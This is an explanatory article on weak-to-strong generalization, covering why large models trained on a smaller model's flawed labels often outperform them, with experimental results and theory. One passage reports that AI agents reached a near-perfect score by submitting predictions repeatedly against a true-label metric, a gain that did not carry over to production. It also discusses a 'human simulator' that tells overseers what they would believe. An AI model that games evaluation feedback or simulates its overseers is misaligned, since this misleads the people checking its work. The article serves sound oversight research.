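# Why strong models might generalize beyond weak labels: salience, natural concepts and pretraining

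## What does it mean for a model to generalize beyond weak labels?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a strong model, trained on a weaker model's flawed answers, to become more accurate than the weaker model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, named the phenomenon. It addressed how people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check, such as a million lines of intricate code. Because this problem was hard to study directly, the experiments used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system, though people may not make the same kinds of mistakes as small models. The large model was usually more accurate than its supervisor, and there was no settled explanation for why.

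### Pretraining, fine-tuning and probes

Developers build a large language model in stages, starting with pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, takes weeks or months, and produces a "base model" that has broad information but is not specialized for any task. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a much smaller dataset suited to a particular purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, each example has a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Because fine-tuning starts from the base model, whatever the model learned in pretraining remains available, and much of the debate about weak labels depends on this.

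When a model processes an input, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, whose pattern is the model's representation of the input. The representation of a film review might encode its length, its language and whether the critic liked the film. To check for the critic's verdict, researchers freeze the model, collect the activations for a few thousand reviews whose verdicts are known, and train a linear probe on them. The probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "favourable" if the total is above some threshold. The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which used such classifiers as measuring instruments. A probe's accuracy on new inputs measures how cleanly a flat boundary separates the two classes in the space of activations.

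A high score means that the information is present and easy to read off, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. A low score is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or may be in the activations in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

### The three-model experiment

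One task that Burns and colleagues used is a set of school-level science questions. Each item pairs a question with a proposed answer and is labeled 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The experiment needs three models.

1. The experimenters split the data in half and fine-tune a small base model on the first half, with the correct answers (the true labels). This model is the weak supervisor. They then run it on the second half and keep its predictions, mistakes included. Those are the weak labels. In the language tasks they are probabilities, so the supervisor can label an answer "70% likely to be correct".
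2. They fine-tune a large base model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the true ones. This model is the student.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large base model on true labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do at the task with perfect supervision.

The experimenters then evaluated all three models on the same test set, using true labels. The split matters because a supervisor that labelled its own training examples would look far more reliable than it is. For the same reason, the team kept questions that shared a premise in the same half. Every model came from the GPT-4 family and had the same general architecture and pretraining data. The family spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

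The score that summarizes the result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones would have. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than the supervisor.

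PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many points of accuracy the student gained. With a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, a student at 89% also scores 0.5, though its one-point gain could easily be noise. A better student can also have a lower PGR, as happened in a small side experiment by Burns and colleagues. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for two larger vision models that had learned from images without any labels. They froze both models and trained only linear probes on them. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The probe on the smaller student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of about 0.58. The probe on the larger student reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only about 0.42.

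That experiment also shows that a student can beat its supervisor without any change to its representations, because a probe can only use what a frozen model already encodes. The team found much the same on language tasks when they trained only linear classifiers for both supervisor and student. Fine-tuning gave higher accuracy, but the trends were the same with both methods.

### The results of 2023

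Generalization was strongest on the 22 language tasks, which covered ethics, common sense, logical inference, sentiment and more. All were converted to yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. Students almost always beat their supervisors. PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and it rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. For the largest students, it was often above 0.5.

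The results on chess were more mixed. The model reads a game as a list of moves and predicts the best next move. PGR could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, which is the opposite of the pattern in language. Some large students with very weak supervisors even played worse than the same base model without fine-tuning. PGR doesn't show this drop because it measures improvement over the supervisor, not over the base model.

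Reward modelling is the task closest to what alignment researchers need. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. On OpenAI's ChatGPT data, the students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap, and almost never more than a fifth, even when supervisor and student were close in size. The team concluded that plain human supervision would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They also listed the difference between the language results and the reward-modelling results as an open question, which any explanation of weak-to-strong generalization should address. If strong models could simply recognize and ignore bad labels, we would expect the students to have recovered more than a tenth of the gap.

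These results come from the simplest recipe, which others have since repeated. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B, which is some sixteen times larger. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover. On four others, all three models were nearly perfect. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used the same design with newer open models and harder tests, and most established methods reached a PGR of around 0.2. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning such methods on chat preferences and reached 0.23 at best.

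A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same chat data within five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The jump on chat data is impressive, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR for each submission. Computing a PGR requires true labels, so nobody supervising a superhuman model would have that feedback. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, they saw no statistically significant improvement. Better methods can therefore beat the 2023 figures in the laboratory, but it remains unclear how well the improvement carries over to other settings.

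### Two rules that fit the labels

Training rewards the student for matching the weak labels, and at least two rules would earn that reward. One is the intended concept, the distinction the labels were meant to convey, which here is whether an answer is correct. The other is "what the supervisor would say", which is whether the small model would call the answer correct. The two rules agree wherever the supervisor is right. Where it is wrong, only the second rule matches the weak labels, so training on those examples rewards the student for copying the supervisor's errors.

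If the supervisor that is right 60% of the time labels 1,000 examples, a student that has learned the intended concept perfectly would match about 600 of those labels, while a student that has learned to predict the supervisor would match all 1,000. Training scores students only on how well they match the labels, so it would strongly favor the second student, even though that student has learned the wrong rule.

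*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this trap two years before the experiments. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond and can predict what the security cameras will show. People want to train it to answer questions about what is really happening in the room, and they label examples by watching the video. One possible result is a "direct translator", which reports what the system's own model of the world implies. Another is a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief fools the cameras, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better, because only it reproduces those mistakes. If they make none, the two fit the training data equally well.

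Burns and colleagues write that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation of the supervisor and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. Their students trained on limited data and copied only some of the supervisor's errors. EleutherAI draws the counterintuitive conclusion that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not being too good at predicting the weak labels, which is the task it is trained on.

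EleutherAI also describes the puzzle in terms of evidence and priors. The weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the truth, but the student may start with a much higher prior on the truth. A rough calculation shows how much higher it would need to be. Someone who knows the true answers, and knows that 40% of the labels are wrong but not which, still needs about 0.97 bits of information per label to reproduce the list, while someone who can predict the supervisor exactly needs none. Over 1,000 labels, the supervisor's rule therefore gains an advantage of about 970 bits, and to offset it the prior would have to favour the truth by a factor of about 2^970.

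A prior this lopsided is not absurd, because 970 bits is only about 120 bytes, and it would be very hard to describe the quirks of a neural network with half a billion parameters in so little space. However, the advantage of copying the supervisor grows with every new label, so a large enough dataset would eventually outweigh any fixed prior. A student might also copy just the supervisor's more regular mistakes, which would take far fewer bits to describe than the whole network. Training by gradient descent is also not literally Bayesian inference, so the calculation shows what kind of preference the student would need, but not whether the student has it.

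### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Burns and colleagues hope that the student already has the ability it needs, so the supervisor's labels only have to elicit it. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should already have some representation of whether the code does what the user asked. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the research, likewise describes the goal as drawing out latent knowledge instead of teaching new tasks from scratch.

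Labels that only need to indicate which task is wanted can be wrong quite often and still be good enough, but labels that have to teach the task need to be much more accurate. Someone who learns chess entirely from a poor player will learn that player's blunders. A grandmaster who watches the same player for a minute, just to find out whether the game is chess or draughts, won't pick them up.

There is some direct evidence that the larger models had the relevant abilities before fine-tuning. On seven of the language tasks, the researchers compared fine-tuning with a prompt that included only five correctly labelled examples and left the model's weights unchanged. The prompt did poorly with small models, but with the largest it came close to fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Five examples are too few to teach a model science, so most of what the prompt brought out must have been in the model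 already.

Still, PGR does not distinguish eliciting from teaching. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as roughly all of the strong model's knowledge about the task, but a model trained on thousands of true labels may also learn something new from them. If it does, part of the gap between student and ceiling reflects knowledge the student never had, so a PGR below 1 does not prove that hidden ability remains. After several modifications failed to improve consistently on the basic recipe, EleutherAI suggested that the recipe may already elicit nearly all of the model's ability on these tasks.

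Researchers have proposed three kinds of explanation for why a student would pass over a rule that fits its training data better than the one it learns. The first is that the student cannot fit some of the supervisor's errors, or does not in practice, and so filters them out. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe this as a key mechanism in the existing mathematical theory. The second is that the intended concept is already salient to the student, meaning that the student uses it readily even when little evidence points to it. The third is that pretraining has placed the student so close to the right answer that even flawed labels push it the right way, at least for a while. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result of this kind for a simplified model of learning. All three explanations could be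 true of the same student at once, which makes it difficult to test one against another.

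## How can a student end up more accurate than its supervisor?

Training searches the functions the student can represent for the one that best fits the weak labels. If the student can't represent some of the supervisor's mistakes, even the best fit leaves them out, and the student ends up more accurate than the labels it learned from. Theorists have proved several versions of this idea, but each proof needs assumptions about the student, the data or the training that large fine-tuned models may not satisfy.

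### Errors the student cannot represent

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies a student whose representation stays frozen while training adjusts only the last layer, as with a linear probe. The student predicts a number, and the loss is the average squared difference between the prediction and the label.

The proof treats every function as a point in a space with one coordinate for each possible input. The squared distance between two functions is the average squared difference between their predictions. The student's last layer can compute any weighted sum of the student's activations, so the functions it can compute form a flat sheet in this space. The proof assumes that the true function lies on this sheet. The supervisor has a different representation, so its function usually lies off the sheet.

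Now split the supervisor's error into a part *a* that runs along the sheet and a part *b* that is perpendicular to it, so that supervisor = truth + a + b. For any function *s* on the sheet, Pythagoras gives:

squared distance from s to the supervisor = |truth + a − s|² + |b|²

Training can only change the first term, which falls to zero when s = truth + a. The trained student therefore reproduces all of *a* and none of *b*. Its squared error is |a|², while the supervisor's is |a|² + |b|². The student's error is lower by |b|², which is also the average disagreement that remains between the student and the weak labels. Charikar and colleagues call this disagreement the misfit.

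Suppose the supervisor's error has size 1 along the sheet and size 2 perpendicular to it, so its squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. The student keeps only the part along the sheet, so its squared error is 1, and the gain of 4 equals the misfit. If the two sizes are swapped, the supervisor's squared error is still 5, but the student's is 4, a gain of only 1. How much a student can gain therefore depends on whether it could make the same mistakes as its supervisor, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

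The theorem also covers curved sets of functions, as long as they are convex, meaning that the average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. Because the student is the best fit in the set, a small step from the student towards the truth can't end closer to the supervisor. The angle at the student between the truth and the supervisor is therefore at least 90 degrees, so the gain is at least as large as the misfit, whatever function the supervisor is.

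This result depends heavily on the assumption that the truth is within the student's reach. A student too crude to copy a perfect supervisor would also produce a misfit, but it would be less accurate than the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues relax the assumption in a second theorem, which adds an error term proportional to the square root of the student's best achievable error. The theorem also allows for a limited number of labels by adding terms that shrink with the fourth root of that number, so halving these terms takes sixteen times as many labels. On synthetic data, where a two-layer network supervised an eight-layer one, the gain and the misfit matched almost exactly.

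Squared error suits numerical predictions, but the language tasks in the first section are yes-or-no questions. Developers usually train models on these with cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy. The measure of misfit is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order of the two predictions. If the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 99% and the student gives it 50%, the divergence is about 0.64 in one direction and 1.61 in the other. Ordinary training minimizes the first, but the theorem requires the student to minimize the second.

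A single linear probe also fails the convexity condition, because one probe usually can't output the average of two probes' probabilities. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore average the outputs of *k* probes and train them together, which leaves an error term that shrinks like 1/√k. They tested this with 100 probes, using the smallest GPT-2 model to supervise three larger ones on four language datasets. The students always had a lower test loss than the supervisor, and larger students had more misfit and lower loss. A student that could represent everything its supervisor does would have had no misfit, so a larger model's representation need not contain a smaller one's.

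However, the gains were smaller than the misfits, so the results did not quite satisfy the inequality. Mulgund and Pabbaraju said this was largely because the assumption about the truth did not hold, since their students had a substantial test loss even when trained on true labels. When they measured losses against the best student available instead of the true labels, gain and misfit matched much more closely. The theorem also concerns loss, whereas PGR measures accuracy, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers.

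### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

A student may also fail to copy an error because copying it would cause mistakes elsewhere. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate this with a crude supervisor that labels a film review positive if it contains the word "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label.

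Suppose the rule labels the review "an incredible waste of two hours" positive, which is wrong, but correctly labels three paraphrases negative because they use the word "horrible". If the student gives paraphrases the same answer, it must call all four reviews positive or all four negative. Calling them positive contradicts three weak labels and calling them negative contradicts one, so the student fits the weak labels best by getting all four right. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction. The student will also call a fifth paraphrase, "two hours I'll never get back", negative, even though it contains neither word and so has no label, which they call coverage expansion.

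The argument needs two conditions, robustness and expansion. Robustness means that the student usually gives an input the same answer as its neighbours, which could be paraphrases or inputs with similar representations. Expansion means that correctly and incorrectly labelled examples are well mixed. If a large enough set contains a fraction *p* of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must include more than a fraction *c* × *p* of the incorrectly labelled ones, where *c* measures the strength of the expansion. This only has to hold for sets that some possible student would classify correctly and robustly.

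The central bound of *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* then has three terms:

student error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2) + a penalty for inputs where the student is not robust

Here α is the supervisor's error rate. Without expansion, *c* is zero and the bound is no better than the supervisor's error rate plus the rate at which the student disagrees with the weak labels. With strong expansion, the middle term is negative. If the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, *c* is 0.8, and a fully robust student disagrees with 15% of the weak labels, the student's error is at most 11%.

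Lang and colleagues checked the conditions on real film reviews. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors, and other language models wrote the paraphrases. Among negative reviews that contained one of the two words, the rule was wrong 11% of the time, while the student was wrong at most 4% of the time over five training runs. Among positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%, so the student did not improve on the rule. The measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and only 0.50 for the positive ones, and the bound correctly separated the two cases. On positive reviews with neither word, which the student had never trained on, it was wrong at most 29% of the time. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one task with a two-word supervisor, and the expansion figures come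 from a random search because finding the exact worst case takes too much computation.

The choice of student matters as much as the data. A classifier that only counts words could put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It would match every weak label and learn nothing beyond the rule. Lang and colleagues prove that the expansion condition fails whenever some function available to the student reproduces all the weak labels. Such a function assigns different labels to a correctly labelled example and its incorrectly labelled neighbour, so it isn't robust there. The examples it classifies correctly and robustly therefore have no incorrectly labelled neighbours, so there is no expansion.

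*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) uses the same framework to study which data a student can learn from. It divides inputs by whether they contain easy patterns, which both models can use, or hard patterns, which only the student can use, or both. In film reviews, the easy pattern might be a word such as "horrible" and the hard pattern might be sarcasm. If a sarcastic review contains "horrible", the supervisor can label it correctly from that word alone. The student also detects the sarcasm, learns that it goes with negative labels, and can then judge sarcastic reviews that contain no such word. The supervisor's labels on those reviews are close to guesses, so the student has to learn the hard pattern from inputs that contain both. The number of these overlapping inputs matters more than the size of the whole dataset.

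Shin and colleagues showed this effect in a simulation that started with 100 examples containing only the easy pattern and 100 containing only the hard one. They then added examples with both patterns, five at a time. Most of the student's improvement over the supervisor came on test inputs with only the hard pattern. On the easy inputs, the student was at first worse than its supervisor because training on noisy labels for the hard inputs had hurt its accuracy, but it caught up as they added more examples with both patterns.

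Real data doesn't come with its patterns marked, so the researchers had to estimate the overlap for language models. They treated inputs on which the supervisor was unsure as having only the hard pattern. Among the remaining inputs, they counted those whose representations resembled the hard ones as overlapping. With Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising linear probes on Llama 3 8B, students generally improved as the share of overlapping examples rose, and on some datasets they came close to the ceiling. On others, there were too few overlapping examples or the estimates were too noisy, and the student did worse than its supervisor. The theory also treats the supervisor's errors on hard inputs as severe noise. If the supervisor made the same mistake on every sarcastic review, the student could learn that mistake instead of the hard pattern.

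### Supervisors whose errors are mostly noise

None of this explains why students beat their supervisors on tasks the supervisor's own representation could handle well. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses that case. In their account, the supervisor has suitable features for the task but learned to use them from a small, noisy set of labels. Its errors are therefore mostly variance, meaning that a different sample of labels would have led to different errors.

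They describe each model by its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in its features that matter for the task. Call this *d_w* for the supervisor and *d_s* for the student, and let *d_o* measure how far the two sets of directions overlap. When the student trains on *N* weak labels, the variances are:

supervisor: K × d_w

student: K × [d_o + (d_s / N)(d_w − d_o)]

*K* is the same in both lines and depends on the noise and on the number of labels the supervisor trained on. The student inherits the supervisor's variance in the directions they share, and more weak labels don't remove it. In the supervisor's other directions, the errors act like independent noise for the student and average out as *N* grows.

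One of their simulations used a supervisor with 200 dimensions and a student with 100. With an overlap of 10 and 1,000 weak labels, the formula gives the student 29 units of variance, against the supervisor's 200. With an overlap of 90, the student's variance rises to 101, and no number of extra labels could bring it below 90. Dong and colleagues give the example of two ways to recognize a make of car, by its logo or by its body shape. A supervisor that has learned to judge shape from too few examples will make odd mistakes about shapes. These mistakes have little to do with logos, so they look random to a student that relies on logos.

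The formula assumes that both models could represent the task almost perfectly and that noise therefore accounts for most of the error. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise until it contributed about as little error as the models' own limitations, the student could fail to beat its supervisor. In the high-overlap simulation, the student beat its supervisor but was less accurate than a copy of the strong model trained directly on the supervisor's small set of true labels. They also trained linear probes to estimate age from photographs of faces, with five image models of different sizes as supervisors and a CLIP model as the student. As the theory predicts, the share of the gap that the student recovered was closely related to the overlap and to the intrinsic dimensions.

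*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) describes a student that, unlike those discussed so far, can match every weak label, and does, yet still generalizes. As the problem grows, the supervisor's accuracy on a two-way choice approaches 50%, the level of chance. The student's features include all of the supervisor's, so it could represent the supervisor exactly. Yet as the number of weak labels increases, the student's accuracy goes from chance to nearly perfect. In some versions of the problem, the same strong model does no better than chance when trained directly on the true labels used to train the supervisor, because there are too few of them.

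The student can be more accurate than its supervisor because it has many more features than labels. A few features, including the true distinction, vary strongly from input to input, and the rest vary only slightly. Training picks the smallest weights that fit the labels. The weights on the strong features capture the faint signal that the labels share, while tiny weights spread over the many weak features fit the errors. On a new input, the effects of those tiny weights mostly cancel out. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

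Nearly random labels can be enough to train an accurate student, even though the supervisor's errors here are not independent and so can't simply be averaged away. The setting is very favourable, though. Wu and Sahai assume that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution and that the student's representation emphasizes the true distinction more than the supervisor's does, so the student starts with a strong preference for the right answer. With far more labels than features, the student could also no longer fit the errors without affecting its other predictions, and it would converge on the supervisor's rule.

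### Errors that take longer to learn

Even if a student is able to copy all of its supervisor's errors, training may end before it does. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses this possibility in a setup that Medvedev and colleagues introduced in 2025. The student and the supervisor are both two-layer networks. The first layer is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second. The two models differ only in width, the number of neurons.

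The supervisor trains on the true function with unlimited data, so all its errors come from having too few neurons. The student is infinitely wide. It starts from zero and learns from the supervisor's outputs by gradient descent. Any function here breaks down into components, rather as a sound breaks down into tones, and the student learns each one at its own speed:

share of component i learned by time t = 1 − e^(−ψ_i t)

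The student learns smooth components, which have a large ψ, much faster than rapidly oscillating ones, which have a small ψ. For inputs with *d* dimensions, a component of degree *k* takes time of order d^(k+1) to learn, where a higher degree means faster oscillation. With 100 dimensions, a component of degree four takes roughly 10,000 times as long as one of degree two.

If the true function is smooth and the supervisor's errors oscillate, the student learns the truth before it learns much of the errors. If training never stops, the student reproduces the supervisor exactly. Suppose the truth is a single component of degree *k₀* and the supervisor has d^α neurons, with α greater than *k₀*. The supervisor's error is of order d^−(α−k₀), and a student that stops at the right time has an error of the order of its square. For a function of degree two and a supervisor with d³ neurons, the supervisor's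 error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d². Medvedev and colleagues proved that no stopping time can do better than the square for this type of network.

The improvement can be smaller when the truth has several components. In one example by Oliveira and Paquette, the truth is almost entirely of degree two with a very faint part of degree four, and the supervisor has d⁵ neurons. By the time the student has learned the faint part, it has also copied the supervisor's errors of degree four. The student's error is then of order d⁻⁵ and the supervisor's is of order d⁻³, so the student's error scales as the supervisor's error to the power 5/3 instead of 2. In another example, the supervisor has only d³ neurons and cannot represent the faint part. Most of the supervisor's error comes from this missing part, and no student can improve on that error by more than a constant factor.

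Oliveira and Paquette conclude that a student can suppress its supervisor's variance but cannot recover what the supervisor was unable to represent. Shin and colleagues' student does learn a hard pattern that is invisible to its supervisor, and the results differ because the data differ. In film reviews, sarcasm and the word "horrible" can occur together, so a label that the supervisor based on the word also carries information about the sarcasm. The components in Oliveira and Paquette's random-feature model are uncorrelated by construction, so labels based on some of them carry no information about the others. Their student also starts from zero, so it has no knowledge from pretraining to fill the gap.

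The exact exponents depend on inputs being spread evenly over a sphere and on Gaussian universality, a statistical approximation that Oliveira and Paquette assume but do not prove for this model. Their simulations agree closely with it. The ideal stopping time also depends on the degree of the true function and on the supervisor's error, and someone without true labels would know neither. But if the supervisor can represent the whole function, stopping anywhere within a fairly wide window gives some improvement.

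A penalty on large weights, known as ridge regularization, holds back the slow components in a similar way to early stopping. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that when the supervisor's error is mostly variance, a student with a suitable penalty can always improve the rate at which the error falls as models and datasets grow. In some cases the student reaches the best possible rate even though the supervisor's variance hardly falls.

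### What happens with unlimited labels

As Burns and colleagues expected, a student ends up no more accurate than its supervisor if it has unlimited weak labels, can represent any function, and trains until its loss stops falling. The formulas give the same result, because the misfit is zero, the expansion condition fails, and the student's directions include all of the supervisor's, so both have the same variance. In the random-feature model, the student has trained past every useful stopping time. Each account therefore depends on a limit on the functions the student can represent, the number of labels, or the length of training.

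A shortage of labels might by itself let a student outperform its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether this can happen when the two models have the same capacity and the student is trained to full convergence with no penalty on its weights. In its first setting, both models are linear and the student sees *m* new inputs labelled by the supervisor. The student's weights can then only lie in an *m*-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, so the student can't copy the supervisor completely.

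That restriction removes some of the true signal along with the error. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, a student with *m* labels in *d* dimensions keeps on average a fraction m/d of the supervisor's squared error and loses a fraction 1 − m/d of the true signal. It therefore beats the supervisor only if the supervisor is worse than a model that always predicts zero. To beat a more accurate supervisor, the student needs data or features in which the true signal stands out, so that a few labels capture more of the signal than of the errors.

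For large language models, the least convincing explanation is that the student can't represent its supervisor's errors. Linear probes are limited in this way, but full fine-tuning changes billions of parameters, and a network of that size can probably reproduce most of what a much smaller one computes. If this limit were the main reason for the student's gains, full fine-tuning should shrink those gains, yet Burns and colleagues saw similar trends with both methods.

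Dong and colleagues reasonably reply that fine-tuning changes a large pretrained model so little that the model behaves almost like a linear one. They cite evidence that fine-tuning works mainly in a few directions, and in fewer for stronger models. Large models might therefore be restricted in practice even if they aren't in principle. But Dong and colleagues also note that real features rarely have an exact cutoff. The remaining directions carry small but nonzero weight, so a student with enough labels and training could still use them to copy its supervisor's errors.

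For large fine-tuned models, that therefore leaves a more modest explanation. The student could copy the supervisor's errors, but it learns the intended concept first, and training ends before it learns many of the errors. This fits a short fine-tuning run on a limited dataset, and it allows for students that start to imitate their supervisors when training goes on too long. It may also help explain the poor results on reward modelling, if the supervisor's errors about people's preferences are as easy to learn as the preferences themselves. This is a guess, since these theories have mostly been tested on classification and regression, and Lang and colleagues leave reward modelling to future work.

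The softer version also relies on an assumption in the proofs, that the student learns the truth first. This happens in the random-feature model because the truth is smooth, and in Wu and Sahai's model because the strong features emphasize it. It isn't guaranteed for a language model learning to judge scientific answers. Whether such a model learns "correct" before "what the small model would say" depends on how prominent each concept already is in its representation.

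## Which of the supervisor's errors does the student copy?

If a student learns the intended concept before it learns the supervisor's errors, its accuracy on true labels should rise during training and then fall. Burns and colleagues saw this when the student was much larger than its supervisor. In reward modelling, these students' accuracy often began to drop well before they had finished one pass through the training data. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually kept rising until the end of training.

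In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes examples it has seen many times. These students saw each example at most once, so they must have learned general patterns in the supervisor's errors and applied them to new questions.

To measure the harm from training to the end, the team stopped each student when its accuracy on true labels was highest. This raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels, which is possible without true labels, left the language students' PGR about 10 points lower than the first method did. The real differences may be a little smaller, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

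Another 5 points would still leave most of the reward-modelling gap unrecovered. So errors that students pick up late in training can't be the main reason for those poor results, though errors they learn from the start could be.

### Agreement with the supervisor

A more direct measure of copying is how often the student and supervisor give the same answer on test questions. If the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 10%. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so students were making some of the same mistakes.

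In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's errors on language, chess and reward modelling tasks, even though a larger model has more capacity to fit those errors. The paper suggests that it may be hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited fine-tuning data. However, when the supervisor gets a yes-or-no question wrong, the student can only agree with it or be right. On those tasks, this result therefore shows only that larger students are more accurate on the questions their supervisors miss. The finding also doesn't separate copied errors from those the student would have made anyway.

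Goel, Strüber and colleagues came closer to separating them in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks. The students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. On the other 28.1% they gave the supervisor's wrong answer, although the same base model could learn to answer correctly.

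Students also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute these answers to knowledge gained from the supervisor. Some may be luck, since a second ceiling model would probably be right on some of the questions the first one missed. But if even some came from the supervisor, a student that ignored its supervisor whenever they disagreed would lose correct answers as well as errors.

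### Random errors and regular errors

To find out which errors students copy, Burns and colleagues made weak labels whose errors they controlled. They trained linear probes on one model's activations on the science questions, and used the probes as both supervisors and students. A supervisor could use only some of the activations, while the student could use them all, so the student could match its supervisor exactly by giving the extra activations zero weight. The student nearly matched its supervisor and was barely more accurate.

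The team then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping some true labels at random. The same kind of student became much more accurate than these labels. In a third test, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, so it had copied the supervisor's own errors but not the random ones.

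Random errors cancel out because nothing about a question predicts them. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, about 70% of the labels in any large group of similar questions are right, and the best prediction for the group is the correct answer. If instead the wrong labels are all on the longest 30% of questions, the student can match every label by answering short questions correctly and long ones incorrectly.

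The researchers tested this rule with full fine-tuning. They also made sets of labels with the errors on the shortest questions, on those where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently right. Each set had the same accuracy as a real weak supervisor, but the results varied widely. Students learned the errors on long questions much faster than a real supervisor's errors. Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training.

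In the most extreme test, the team added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's opinion, such as "I think this is correct." The student could then copy the supervisor just by reading that sentence. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a similar result on a quite different task, in which models learn arithmetic on longer and longer numbers from their own answers. The models could recover from random errors in their training data, but the biases in their own answers did more harm than random errors at a similar accuracy. A model can represent its own mistakes, so this case resembles the probe that could match its supervisor exactly.

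Regular errors are not always worse than random ones, though. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) trained models on medical images labelled by BiomedCLIP, an image-and-text model, and compared the results with training on labels that had random errors at the same rate. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On PCAM, a set of tissue images, 27.2% of the labels were wrong, and BiomedCLIP's errors lowered the AUC by 0.09 to 0.11 compared with random errors. On skin lesions the difference reached 0.195. But on chest X-rays with 15 classes, the AUC was 0.027 to 0.044 higher with BiomedCLIP's labels than with random errors, possibly because a wrong label can still carry information. If a model confuses two related lung diseases, its label still indicates that the lung is diseased, while a random label gives the student no information.

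### Rewarding the student's confidence

Burns and colleagues tried to make the weak labels harder to fit with penalties on large weights, dropout, small low-rank updates and extra label noise, but none gave a significant improvement. These methods probably make the intended concept harder to learn, along with the errors.

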